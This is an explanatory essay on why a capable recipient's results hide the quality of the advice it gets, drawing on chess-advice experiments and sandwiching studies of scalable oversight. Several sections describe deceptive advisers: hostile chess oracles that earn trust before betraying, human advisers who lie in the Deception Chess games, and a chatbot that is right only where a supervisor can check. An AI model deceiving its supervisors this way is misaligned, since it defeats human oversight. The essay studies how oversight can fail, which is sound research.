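# Why capable recipients hide the quality of the help they receive

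## How a capable recipient can conceal good or bad help

People usually judge help by how well the recipient does with it. A hospital compares its doctors' diagnoses with and without a software tool, and an AI laboratory counts how many problems a model solves with written instructions. These results depend on the recipient as well as the help. A recipient who would have succeeded anyway, or who recognises and discards bad advice, does well with an excellent adviser and nearly as well with a poor one. The results are then a poor guide to the adviser's quality, and anyone who relies on them may mistake a bad adviser for a good one.

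Suppose a woman does a 20-clue crossword while a friend suggests answers. She is the recipient, the person or AI model that gets the help and produces the scored result. The friend is the adviser, which could also be a document, a tool or another model. Alone she solves 18 clues, so her unaided accuracy is 90%. Her headroom, the share of tasks she fails without help and so the most that help can add, is two clues, or 10%. If the friend knows every answer, she finishes all 20. If the friend is right only half the time, and she ignores the suggestions she knows are wrong, she finishes about 19. Halving the advice quality, meaning how often the help is correct regardless of what she does with it, therefore lowers her result by about one clue.

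Uplift is the result with help minus the result without it, which was two clues with the first friend and one with the second. The word comes from the growing practice of evaluating AI systems with randomised controlled trials, a method borrowed from medicine. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls these trials human uplift studies. Usage of the word varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes improvement. It also notes that the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to what bad actors could do with AI, while OpenAI has applied the word to differences between model versions. As a plain arithmetical difference, uplift can be zero or negative.

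A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that better help cannot raise them noticeably. The same guidelines give the example of experts tested on tasks they already perform almost perfectly, where a null result doesn't show what the AI would do for non-experts. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) gives a slightly different, invented example, in which every patient improves by 15 points on a quality-of-life scale that stops at 100. Patients who start at 40 or 80 register the full 15 points, but those who start at 95 register only 5. A longer scale would capture the rest of their benefit, whereas in the crossword there was nothing left for the friend's extra knowledge to improve.

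### A model with four quantities

A small model makes the dependence exact. It is an illustration, not a description of any particular group of people or machines. A recipient knows the answer to a question with probability s, and the advice is right with probability q, whether or not the recipient knows. Deference, adopting the adviser's answer in place of one's own, can then do harm or good:

- A recipient who knows the answer and hears wrong advice gives way with probability h.
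- A recipient who does not know the answer and hears right advice follows it with probability f.

Knowing the answer and hearing it confirmed always leads to success. Not knowing it and hearing wrong advice, or declining right advice, always leads to failure. Adding up the successful cases gives

success = s(1 − h(1 − q)) + (1 − s)fq

and each unit of advice quality moves the result by sh + (1 − s)f. The simplest case is an ideal listener who never gives way when right and always follows when ignorant, so h = 0 and f = 1.

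| Unaided accuracy | Adviser right 80% of the time | Adviser right 40% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| 30% | 86% | 58% | 28 points |

The advisers differ by 40 points in every row, but the results differ by only 4 points with the strong recipient and 28 with the weak one. Comparisons across rows are even more misleading. The strong recipient scores 94% with the poor adviser, while the weak recipient scores 86% with the good one, so a reader who saw only those two scores would rank the poor adviser above the good one.

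A capable recipient has little room to improve, so even a perfect adviser can add no more than 1 − s. If the recipient also rejects bad advice, an adviser who is always wrong (h = 0) still leaves the recipient at s. The result therefore stays in the narrow range from s to 1, which makes good and bad help hard to tell apart.

Skill conceals the quality of help only if h is smaller than f, that is, if recipients yield to wrong advice when they know better less often than they accept right advice when they do not. This follows from rewriting the effect of advice quality as f − s(f − h). If the two rates are equal, skill makes no difference, so headroom alone is not enough to conceal the quality of help. For example, if the crossword solver writes down whatever her friend says, then h = f = 1 and her score is the friend's, 80% or 40%, however many answers she knew. If h is larger than f, advice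 quality shows *more* clearly in the results of skilled recipients.

Skilled recipients also have more to lose. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), on AI models that review their own answers, points out that a model with high initial accuracy has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to repair. At 90% accuracy, spoiling 5% of the right answers cancels out repairing 45% of the wrong ones. In the crossword model, a 90% recipient with the 40% adviser does worse than she would alone if she yields to more than about 7% of the wrong suggestions.

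The model assumes that advice is equally good on easy and hard questions, which is questionable because advisers often fail on the same questions as recipients. The ideal listener rejects all bad advice, so advice affects her score only on questions she would have missed. If an adviser is right 80% of the time overall but only 35% of the time on the questions that the 90% recipient misses, the ideal listener scores 93.5%, about the same as with the 40% adviser above.

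### Lehner, Mullin and Cohen on decision aids

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) used a version of this arithmetic in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* to examine whether expert systems' recommendations helped users. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user alone is right 60% of the time. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but is no better than chance at choosing which. Weighing and rejecting advice takes time, so the user's accuracy falls to 40% on the problems where they reject it. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%, which is worse than either the aid or the user alone.

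The outcome changes once the user can tell good advice from bad. If the user accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 66%. Lehner and colleagues then paired a worse aid, right only 55% of the time, with a more discerning user, who accepts 90% of its right advice and 10% of its wrong advice. This pair reaches 68%, a higher score than with the better aid, only because the user judges the advice better. They warned that an aid's success does not show that its advice was useful, since the aid may have served as a source of information or the user may have accepted its output routinely.

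They also argued that this kind of discrimination should not be taken for granted, because assuming it means supposing that the less accurate problem solver can outperform the more accurate one before doing any independent work. That is a fair objection to the h < f condition, though it applies mainly to users who look at the advice first. Someone who already has an answer and good grounds for it can treat a conflicting suggestion as a warning about the adviser. How often people and models do so is an empirical question.

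In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) adapted the analysis to present-day AI recommendations on yes-or-no decisions. If seven of ten recommendations are right, a person who follows them all gets seven decisions right, and a person who overrides them all gets three. If the person overrides only some, the result depends on which ones, so even a fairly poor recommender can lead to good decisions if the person catches its mistakes. They add that two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally even though one makes people follow the AI more and the other less.

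### How often recipients give way

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed measures that correspond closely to f and to 1 − h. Its 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict, which was right on half of the 16 reviews. Participants who saw the verdict without an explanation adopted right advice in 29.6% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 28.1%. With h and f that close, skill should conceal almost nothing about the quality of the help. But these participants had little skill at the task. They got only 55.5% right unaided on a two-way choice, so many of their right answers were probably guesses, which they had no particular reason to defend against wrong advice.

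AI models vary far more. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) analysed ten models on a set of four-option questions. After each model answered, a simulated user proposed a wrong option if the answer was right, and the right option if it was wrong. The paper's "selectivity" score is f minus h, the quantity that determines whether skill conceals advice quality. The last column below was not measured in the paper but calculated by putting its rates into the formula above.

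| Model | Unaided accuracy | Gives way to wrong advice (h) | Follows right advice (f) | Change in success if advice quality rises from 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 3.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 8.1 points |
| Gemma3-4B | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | 18.0 points |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 40.0 points |

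None of these models is recent, and some are very small. Eight of the ten had positive selectivity, so they met the condition. SmolLM3-3B adopted every suggestion, so its accuracy would exactly match the adviser's. Gemma3-4B was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that reversed pattern in the average of four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each model answered a question and then read the answers of six simulated peers. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, models that had been right switched to a wrong answer 62.9% of the time. When all six agreed on the right answer, models that had been wrong corrected themselves 51.5% of the time. At those rates, a 40-point difference between advisers would change the accuracy of a 90% recipient by about 25 points and that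 of a 30% recipient by about 22, so the stronger recipient's results would reveal slightly more about the quality of the help. Qu and colleagues suggest that part of the asymmetry arises because the questions a model first got wrong are likely harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped.

Advice quality can also show strongly when one AI model passes its work to another, because even a capable recipient may defer to the message it receives. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reversed the correctness of the incoming message in 11 experimental settings. Corrupting a right conclusion lowered the receiving model's accuracy in every setting, and correcting a wrong conclusion restored it. In 77 of 82 cases where a receiver dropped a right answer, it ended up giving the specific wrong answer in the message.

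### Help that recipients ignore or cannot use

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini are next to each other in the last column of the table for different reasons. Gemini had less than 5% headroom, while GPT-4o-mini had more than 20% but adopted fewer than a third of the right suggestions. In both cases, a much better adviser would barely change the score, and someone who saw only the final scores could not tell which reason applied.

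People often ignore advice too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the rejection of correct AI advice as under-reliance. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so more than two thirds of their overrides went against good advice. Richer displays of the AI's reasoning changed how often participants followed its advice, but didn't make them better at judging when to follow it. Harder questions can remedy a ceiling, but they don't help when the recipient ignores the advice.

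A third kind of flat result, the floor effect, arises when recipients are too weak to use even good help. A listener only has to write down the answer to a crossword clue, but needs considerable skill to use a proof sketch or a laboratory protocol. For example, a recipient might have an unaided accuracy of 5%, never abandon a correct answer, and turn correct advice into a correct result only one time in ten. The 80% adviser would raise this recipient's accuracy to 12.6%, and the 40% adviser would raise it to 8.8%. The 3.8-point difference is almost the same as for the 90% recipient, even though the headroom is 95%.

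Recording the recipient's own answer before the advice arrives helps to separate these cases. If the first answers are mostly right, that suggests the recipient had little room to improve. If a wrong first answer stays the same after correct advice, that suggests the recipient ignored the advice. If the recipient sincerely tries to follow the advice and fails, that suggests they lack the ability to use it. But von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply agreed with it. If a recipient is right 90% of the time and an adviser 80%, and their errors are independent, both are right on 72% of the questions. Only the other 28% can reveal much about how the recipient handles advice.

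### Why this matters for supervising AI

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right, with help such as an argument, a critique or a dispute between two models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that these methods are needed because human supervision is scarce and the supervisors may be less capable than the system. Researchers test a method largely by counting how often judges reach the right verdict with its help.

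A judge who could have answered most of the questions unaided is a poor test of the help. In the model above, a method that supplies right advice 40% of the time raises a 90% judge to 94%, which looks good, but leaves a 30% judge at 58%. The 30% judge is closer to the situation that oversight is for, in which the AI knows things its supervisors do not. A very good method may also show no benefit because its first judges did not need it. Similarly, a safety evaluation that gives experts an AI model and finds no uplift may miss substantial help to novices.

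There is little evidence from practice to correct such mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress on scalable oversight protocols in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using them in production. The evidence therefore comes mostly from experiments, in which researchers determine how much headroom there is by choosing the questions and the judges.

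## Chess players given good, poor and dishonest advice

Chess suits this kind of experiment because researchers can measure the recipient's skill and the quality of the advice separately. Most serious players have an Elo rating, a number that rises when they beat rated opponents and falls when they lose. Chess programs are far stronger than any human, so researchers can use them to check whether advice was right. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested whether good advice helps weaker players catch up with stronger ones. Good advice should narrow the gap if its quality matters less to stronger players, which is also the condition under which a recipient's skill hides the quality of the help.

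### The experiment in Lebanon

The researchers recruited 102 regular tournament players at four events in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. Each player judged which side stood better in 20 positions from real games, and by how much. They had four possible answers: a slight advantage (0.7 of a pawn) or a large one (2.4 pawns), for either White or Black. Someone guessing at random would get 25% right.

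The players evaluated ten positions in each of two rounds. In each round, they had eight minutes to write down their own evaluations, then saw an adviser's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to revise. One of each player's 40 initial and revised answers, drawn at random, earned a $10 voucher if it was right, so players had a reason to take both sets seriously.

One adviser was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, who had a higher rating (2,335) than any participant and was right on 75% of the positions. The other was an unrated casual player who was right on only 15%, which is worse than guessing. Every player got advice from both, one in each round, so recipients of each skill level got advice of each quality level (a crossed design). The researchers told 54 players which adviser's answers they were seeing, and told the other 48 only that the answers were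 equally likely to come from either. For the analysis, they split the sample into halves by rating, though most of the weaker half had no official rating.

| Players | Adviser | Right before advice | Right after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | Good | 41.2% | 50.8% | +9.6 points |
| Stronger half | Poor | 42.4% | 38.4% | −4.0 points |
| Weaker half | Good | 32.9% | 42.5% | +9.6 points |
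| Weaker half | Poor | 29.4% | 26.1% | −3.3 points |

Good advice raised both halves by exactly the same amount. The losses from poor advice were small enough to be chance.

### Final scores and changes give different answers

The stronger players' final scores differed by 12.4 points between the two advisers, compared with 16.4 for the weaker players, so by this measure the stronger players' results partly hid the difference between the advisers. When scores are measured as change from each group's starting point, the gap is 13.6 points for the stronger players and 12.9 for the weaker ones, so the stronger players' results show the difference slightly more clearly.

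The discrepancy arose before anyone saw any advice. The weaker players happened to start 3.5 points higher in the good adviser's round than in the poor adviser's, while the stronger players started 1.2 points lower. Measuring the change from first to final score removes these differences, which a comparison of final scores would attribute to the advisers. The change is probably the steadier measure here because about three quarters of the answers stayed the same after the advice, so any luck in the first answers carried over into the final ones.

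Bouacida and colleagues had committed in advance to a test that compared final scores under two pairings of players with advisers. When the weaker half got good advice and the stronger half got poor advice, 40.5% of answers were right. With the pairing reversed, 38.4% were right. The first pairing should score higher if skill conceals advice quality. It did, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. In all four regressions that used each player's rating instead of the two halves, the adviser's quality also mattered less as ratings rose, though only one estimate came near the usual standard of significance.

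The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the first pairing reached 44.5%, about 6 points above the second, and concluded that the sample was big enough to reveal any large effect. But each pairing averages two groups, so the pairings would differ by 6 points only if advice quality changed the weaker players' results by about 12 points more than the stronger players'. Even with the simple model's ideal listeners, the two advisers would produce results about 41 points apart at the weaker half's unaided accuracy and about 35 points apart at the stronger half's, a difference of only about 6 points. The test would probably have missed a difference that small, so its null result is weak evidence against concealment.

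### Why the stronger players concealed so little

Without advice, the stronger half of the players got 41.8% right, averaged over both rounds, and the weaker half got 31.2%, so both groups had plenty of room to improve. The groups were also close in skill, because the researchers split one pool of tournament players in half. Comparing grandmasters with beginners would have given a sharper contrast.

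The players also ignored much of the advice. The next table shows how often players kept their first answer when it differed from the adviser's.

| What the player knew about the adviser | Stronger half kept own answer | Weaker half kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 2,335 | 52.5% | 46.8% |
| Unrated casual player | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| Equally likely to be either | 79.7% | 64.3% |

Players who did not know which adviser they had relied too much on their own judgment. An even mixture of the two advisers is right 45% of the time, slightly more often than the average player in the stronger half and much more often than the average player in the weaker half. The players did not know these percentages, but most would have scored higher by copying every answer. The full 60-point difference between the advisers would then have appeared in the scores of both halves.

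These players also showed little sign of defending their right answers more firmly than their wrong ones, as concealment requires. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could distinguish good advice from bad when they did not know its source. Players were no more willing to follow advice on positions that the group as a whole found hard than on easier ones.

Weaker players gave way to advisers more often than stronger players did, but gained no more from the good adviser. One likely reason is that they often gave way only in part. When they disagreed with an adviser they knew to be the master, they adopted the master's exact answer 39.2% of the time and moved only partway toward it another 12.3% of the time. Stronger players adopted the exact answer 42.5% of the time and moved partway 2.5% of the time. Moving partway usually earned nothing, because only the exact answer counted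 and the master's was usually right.

The researchers also estimated how many points players lost by ignoring good advice. They compared the players' scores with those of someone who follows an adviser whenever the adviser is more accurate. By this measure, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the weaker half lost 30 points and the stronger half lost 22. Much of that 8-point gap follows from the groups' different starting scores. Copying the master throughout would have brought almost everyone to 75%, and both groups gained 9.6 points, so the group that started 8.3 points lower also finished 8.3 points further below the score it could have reached.

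*Why don't we listen to experts?*, a Lancaster University news article on the study, gives Foucart's view that the best players were the readiest to take an expert's advice where doing so would help them. The difference between 42.5% and 39.2% only weakly supports this, and stronger players kept their own answers more often in every row of the table. It is less clear why players were so stubborn. Those who said they liked to be in control were no more likely than others to keep their answers. Writing down an answer first may have made players more attached to it, although Bouacida and colleagues note that seeing the advice first can also push people away from the advice.

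### Oracles that may be friendly or hostile

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment in which a chess player's adviser may give deliberately bad advice, whereas both advisers in Lebanon were trying to give the right answer. The adviser would be an oracle, meaning an AI that can affect the world only by sending messages. This restriction might make a very capable system less dangerous. The paper suggests using machine learning to create two kinds of chess oracle: a friendly one that would help the player win, and a hostile one that would give plausible advice that leads to defeat. The player would get one of them at random and know only the odds. Because the odds would make always obeying the oracle worse than always ignoring it, a player could benefit only by following its advice selectively.

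The proposal deals with several of the problems that arose in Lebanon. The opponent would be as strong as the player is without the oracle, so the player would score about 50% alone, leaving as much room for bad advice to do harm as for good advice to help. The experiment could also require the player to choose a move before seeing the oracle's message, and then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. This would show directly whether the player was listening.

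A player who is almost certainly losing has little reason to refuse advice, even from an oracle that is probably hostile. Researchers therefore can't tell from deference in such positions whether the player can judge advice. Miller and colleagues suggested tracking the player's estimated chance of winning throughout the game to address this. Another solution is to use a version of the board game Go in which the player tries to maximise the final score, so that the player nearly always still has points to lose.

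A hostile oracle has to offer some strong moves to earn the player's trust, but these may put the player in a position good enough to win without further help. This is more likely with a capable player, who needs less of an advantage to win. If that happens, the result would be the same as with a friendly oracle.

Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when good results should earn trust. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, and before each choice an oracle, which may be friendly or hostile, suggests a door. If the first suggestion leads to the great prize, the oracle must be friendly, because a hostile one would never give away so much to gain trust for the second choice. But if one door hides a trap that works only when opened second, and the trap does more harm than the great prize does good, a hostile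 oracle would gladly give up the great prize first. An excellent first result would then no longer show whether the oracle was friendly.

### The Deception Chess games

Two years later, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as Zane organised games with human advisers and described the first in *Deception Chess* (2023). A weak player faced a chess program while three better players offered advice. One was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make the player lose. The games were meant as a small model of people using AI systems for AI safety research when they cannot be sure the systems are honest.

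The design needs advisers who reliably beat the opponent and an opponent who reliably beats the player. If the player could win alone, a win would not show whether the advice helped. If the advisers could not beat the opponent, even a player who always recognised the honest advice might lose. With these differences in skill, a win suggests that the player found and used good advice. A loss is harder to interpret, because the player would probably have lost anyway. An opponent whom the player usually beats would be better for measuring how much harm dishonest advisers can do.

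In the first game, the player, Alex, played at a strength of roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers at 1500 to 1600. Zane could not find an opponent that fitted properly between those levels, and put the program used, Komodo 12, at 1200 to 1300. If these guesses are right, the standard Elo formula gives Alex a score of about 9% against the program without help, and an adviser about 85%. Alex played no unaided games for comparison.

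Alex won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. He had concentrated on judging the moves and had not tried to test the advisers. He said the advisers suggested many good moves he would not otherwise have considered, and that he found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one.

The win is weak evidence of how Alex would fare against determined liars. For the first half of the game, the two dishonest advisers mostly suggested good moves to build trust. One of them, Aphyer, had planned to betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the chance never really came. Miller and colleagues had foreseen a similar difficulty for a hostile oracle. At move 21, Aphyer accidentally rescued Alex. The honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move, and Aphyer, who privately thought it was the best move, invented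 a worry that the queen might get trapped. Computer analysis after the game showed that the danger was real. An adviser's honesty is therefore a poor guide to the quality of their advice, which a chess program could have measured for every suggestion.

The second game had a wider gap in skill, and the player lost. He was new to chess, his opponent was a weaker version of the same program, and his advisers had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com. He made the decisive mistake at move 22, when he was short of time and captured a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. Afterwards he was sure that the dishonest adviser had been lying. When he learned that there had been two liars, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

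The player who misjudged his advisers won, and the one who judged them well lost. Some of the losing player's trouble looks like a floor effect, since he misread chess notation and made at least one move that nobody had recommended. He could have made these errors with three honest advisers, so counting them as successes for the liars would be wrong, though people who rely on expert AI systems may well make similar ones.

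According to a later comment on *Deception Chess*, Zane organised only these two games. Even if the games had been identical in design, one win in two is compatible with a true winning rate from about 1% to 99%. It would take roughly 58 games of each kind to distinguish reliably between players who win half their games and players who win three quarters. At two and a half hours a game, that is nearly 300 hours of play, with three advisers present throughout.

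Single positions would be much quicker. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane asked for positions with one clearly best move that the advisers would almost always find but the player could not find alone. That would give the player close to 100% headroom and the honest adviser close to 100% accuracy. Zane preferred positions that depend on long-term judgement, because a player can often check a short forcing sequence without trusting anyone.

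Chess positions for testing deceptive advice are hard to choose well. In November 2023, Richard Willis published two, in a post listed under *Chess* on LessWrong, with arguments he had written for an honest and a deceptive AI. A reader rated about 2100 preferred the worse move in the first position, while one rated about 1400 chose the better move in both. Willis later decided that the two moves in the first position were too close in strength. Choosing the worse one was therefore little evidence that a reader had been deceived.

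## People answering exam questions with an unreliable chatbot

A chess program can show afterwards whether an adviser recommended a good move, but people who supervise an AI system that knows more than they do have no such check. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed studying this problem using existing models, with a method she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The first group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, and the experts then check the result.

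One of Cotra's examples is a model that writes short computer programs. Software engineers would first train it with demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot code would then try to match that performance, perhaps by having other models explain technical terms or by splitting each problem among many people. In the discussion under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra agreed with a reader that the experts must stay out of the training entirely. If they helped, the experiment would no longer resemble a future where nobody has the expertise to help.

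Sandwiching ensures that there is room for improvement, because the less capable group often fails alone. But an improvement may come from what these people already know rather than from supervising the model well. Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for instance, non-experts direct a model that writes software plans, and an expert who took no part in the work evaluates the plans.

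### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, carried out a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could only chat with the model, not train it, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. The model was a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, which made frequent mistakes. There were two sets of four-option questions:

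- MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Many require specialised knowledge, such as the legal term for a restriction on how a buyer may subdivide land.
- QuALITY tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words, which people normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they could not read the whole story, but the chatbot had the full text.

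The time limit turned competent readers into non-experts, a shortcut that a reader of Cotra's post had also suggested.

The data-labelling company Surge AI hired ten people, five for each set. Each answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after every question, though real supervisors would not. Bowman and colleagues allowed this so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked, but accuracy barely improved from the first half of the assisted questions to the second.

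| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Uplift was therefore 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. People with the chatbot also beat its best unaided score by about 10 points on both, so they can't simply have copied its answers. Bowman and colleagues called the results encouraging, but did not think plain conversation would be enough to supervise more capable systems. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and some of their most confident answers were wrong.

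These averages leave out two of the ten participants. One got 84% of the MMLU questions right without help, and another got 89% on QuALITY. Both outscored the model, but the design requires participants to know less than the model does. The MMLU participant could have gained at most 16 points, less than the other four gained on average, and the QuALITY participant at most 11. Including them would probably have made the chatbot look less helpful. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that excluding them also made it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help.

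### Shorter conversations, better answers

Participants said they asked the chatbot for individual facts before asking about the whole question, or presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. If these methods produced the gains, the experiment would be evidence that people can supervise a model by cross-examining it.

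In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for much of the MMLU result. They counted the messages participants sent before answering. The extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the same kind of count for Bowman's team's repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

| Questions | Messages before a right answer | Messages before a wrong answer |
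|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, stronger model | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, stronger model | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with wrong answers in both datasets. In the original data, the odds of a right answer fell by about 7% with each additional message, and participants were most accurate when they asked the chatbot nothing. On QuALITY, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

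Recchia and colleagues argued that the MMLU pattern fits a strategy in which people answer on their own when they know the answer and defer to the model otherwise. Someone who knows the answer has little reason to talk to the chatbot.

This evidence is only correlational. Hard questions would produce the same pattern, because people discuss them for longer and also get them wrong more often. The counts therefore don't show that further questioning did harm. A short conversation may also mean that the participant already knew the answer, checked it quickly or accepted whatever the chatbot said. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary how long participants could talk to the chatbot, or record their answers before the conversation. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gains.

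### How answering or deferring beats both partners

Suppose a woman takes an exam with 100 four-option questions. She knows the answers to 40, and she knows which 40 they are. She guesses on the other 60 and gets 15 right, so she scores 55 on her own. A chatbot is right on 60% of the questions, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the 40 she knows herself and copies the chatbot on the rest, she gets 40 + 36 = 76 right.

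She beats her unaided score by 21 and the chatbot's by 16 without detecting any of its errors through questioning. She hands it 60 questions and accepts all 24 of its wrong answers. As the ideal listener from the crossword model, she only needs to know which questions she can't answer herself.

Her 16-point advantage over the chatbot comes entirely from questions she knows the answer to and the chatbot gets wrong. The advantage shrinks as the chatbot gets more of those questions right.

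| Chatbot right on the 40 she knows | Chatbot right on the other 60 | Chatbot alone | Woman with chatbot | Her advantage over the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36 | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| 34 | 36 | 70 | 76 | 6 |
| 40 | 36 | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| 40 | 54 | 94 | 94 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the chatbot improves from 60% to 76%, but her score with it stays the same because it improves only on questions she would have answered correctly anyway. In the last row her score is much higher, but she would have done just as well by copying every answer, and she catches none of the six remaining errors.

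The strategy would also fail against a deceptive model. If the chatbot were right on every question she could check and wrong on all the others, she would score 40, 15 fewer than she would get by guessing.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the MMLU result. People who know 43% of the answers and guess at the rest would score about 57% alone, as the participants did. If they deferred on the other 57% of questions to a chatbot that was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, because the chatbot was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, while participants may have got better answers from it than it gave when asked directly. A similar calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, fairly close to the actual 76.8%, even though the strategy was probably of little use there. A matching total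 is therefore weak evidence of how participants reached it.

Other studies show more directly that a pair can beat both its members without catching errors. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) describes three tasks in which people who saw an AI's answer, confidence and explanation were more accurate than either unaided people or the AI. But they did worse than unaided people on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, so their whole advantage over unaided people came from the questions it got right.

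Some evidence also suggests that people can add little to a model's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared laypeople with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on eight sets of questions. The model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority human answer was correct on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between the two answers could have raised the model's score by at most 8.9 percentage points. Using the model's and the people's confidence to choose between their answers raised the score by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had excluded a ninth set because the model already answered 98.3% of it correctly.

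Experts might have added more than these laypeople did, particularly on the science questions. But as long as a model's knowledge grows faster than its supervisors' does, the overlap between what they know and what it knows will tend to increase. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds mathematically that the more a person's information overlaps with an AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two together can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

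### Why the story questions were different

Choosing when to answer and when to defer to the chatbot depends on already knowing some of the answers. An MMLU participant might remember a historical date or a point of law, but QuALITY participants were asked about stories they had not read. Recchia and colleagues think this is probably why the length of the conversation did not predict accuracy on QuALITY.

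Participants could still have found some answers by skimming, since they got 48.6% right on their own and guessing would have given 25%. But they had only five minutes for both skimming and chatting, so working out an answer first left less time for the chatbot.

Unlike MMLU, QuALITY also gave participants a way to check the chatbot. Bowman and colleagues report that participants asked the chatbot for a quotation containing the answer and then searched the story for that quotation. When the chatbot paraphrased, they searched for distinctive terms it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". Testing the model's claims against evidence is closer to what supervision requires, so the QuALITY result is better evidence for oversight than the MMLU result. However, it applies to supervisors who have the evidence at hand and lack only the time to read it.

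### Questions that participants could not answer alone

If participants had succeeded on MMLU mainly by using their own knowledge, most of the benefit should disappear on questions outside that knowledge. Recchia and colleagues tested this with two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, of which the model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly. Participants recorded their own answers, talked to the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half also read arguments the model had written for both options.

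According to Recchia and colleagues, participants got 55% right before the conversation, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who knew one answer in ten and guessed the rest would score the same. If that person answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, they would reach 77.5%, only 2.5 points above the model's 75%.

Participants without the prepared arguments got 69% right, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The model helped both groups improve on their initial answers, but they would have done at least as well by copying it.

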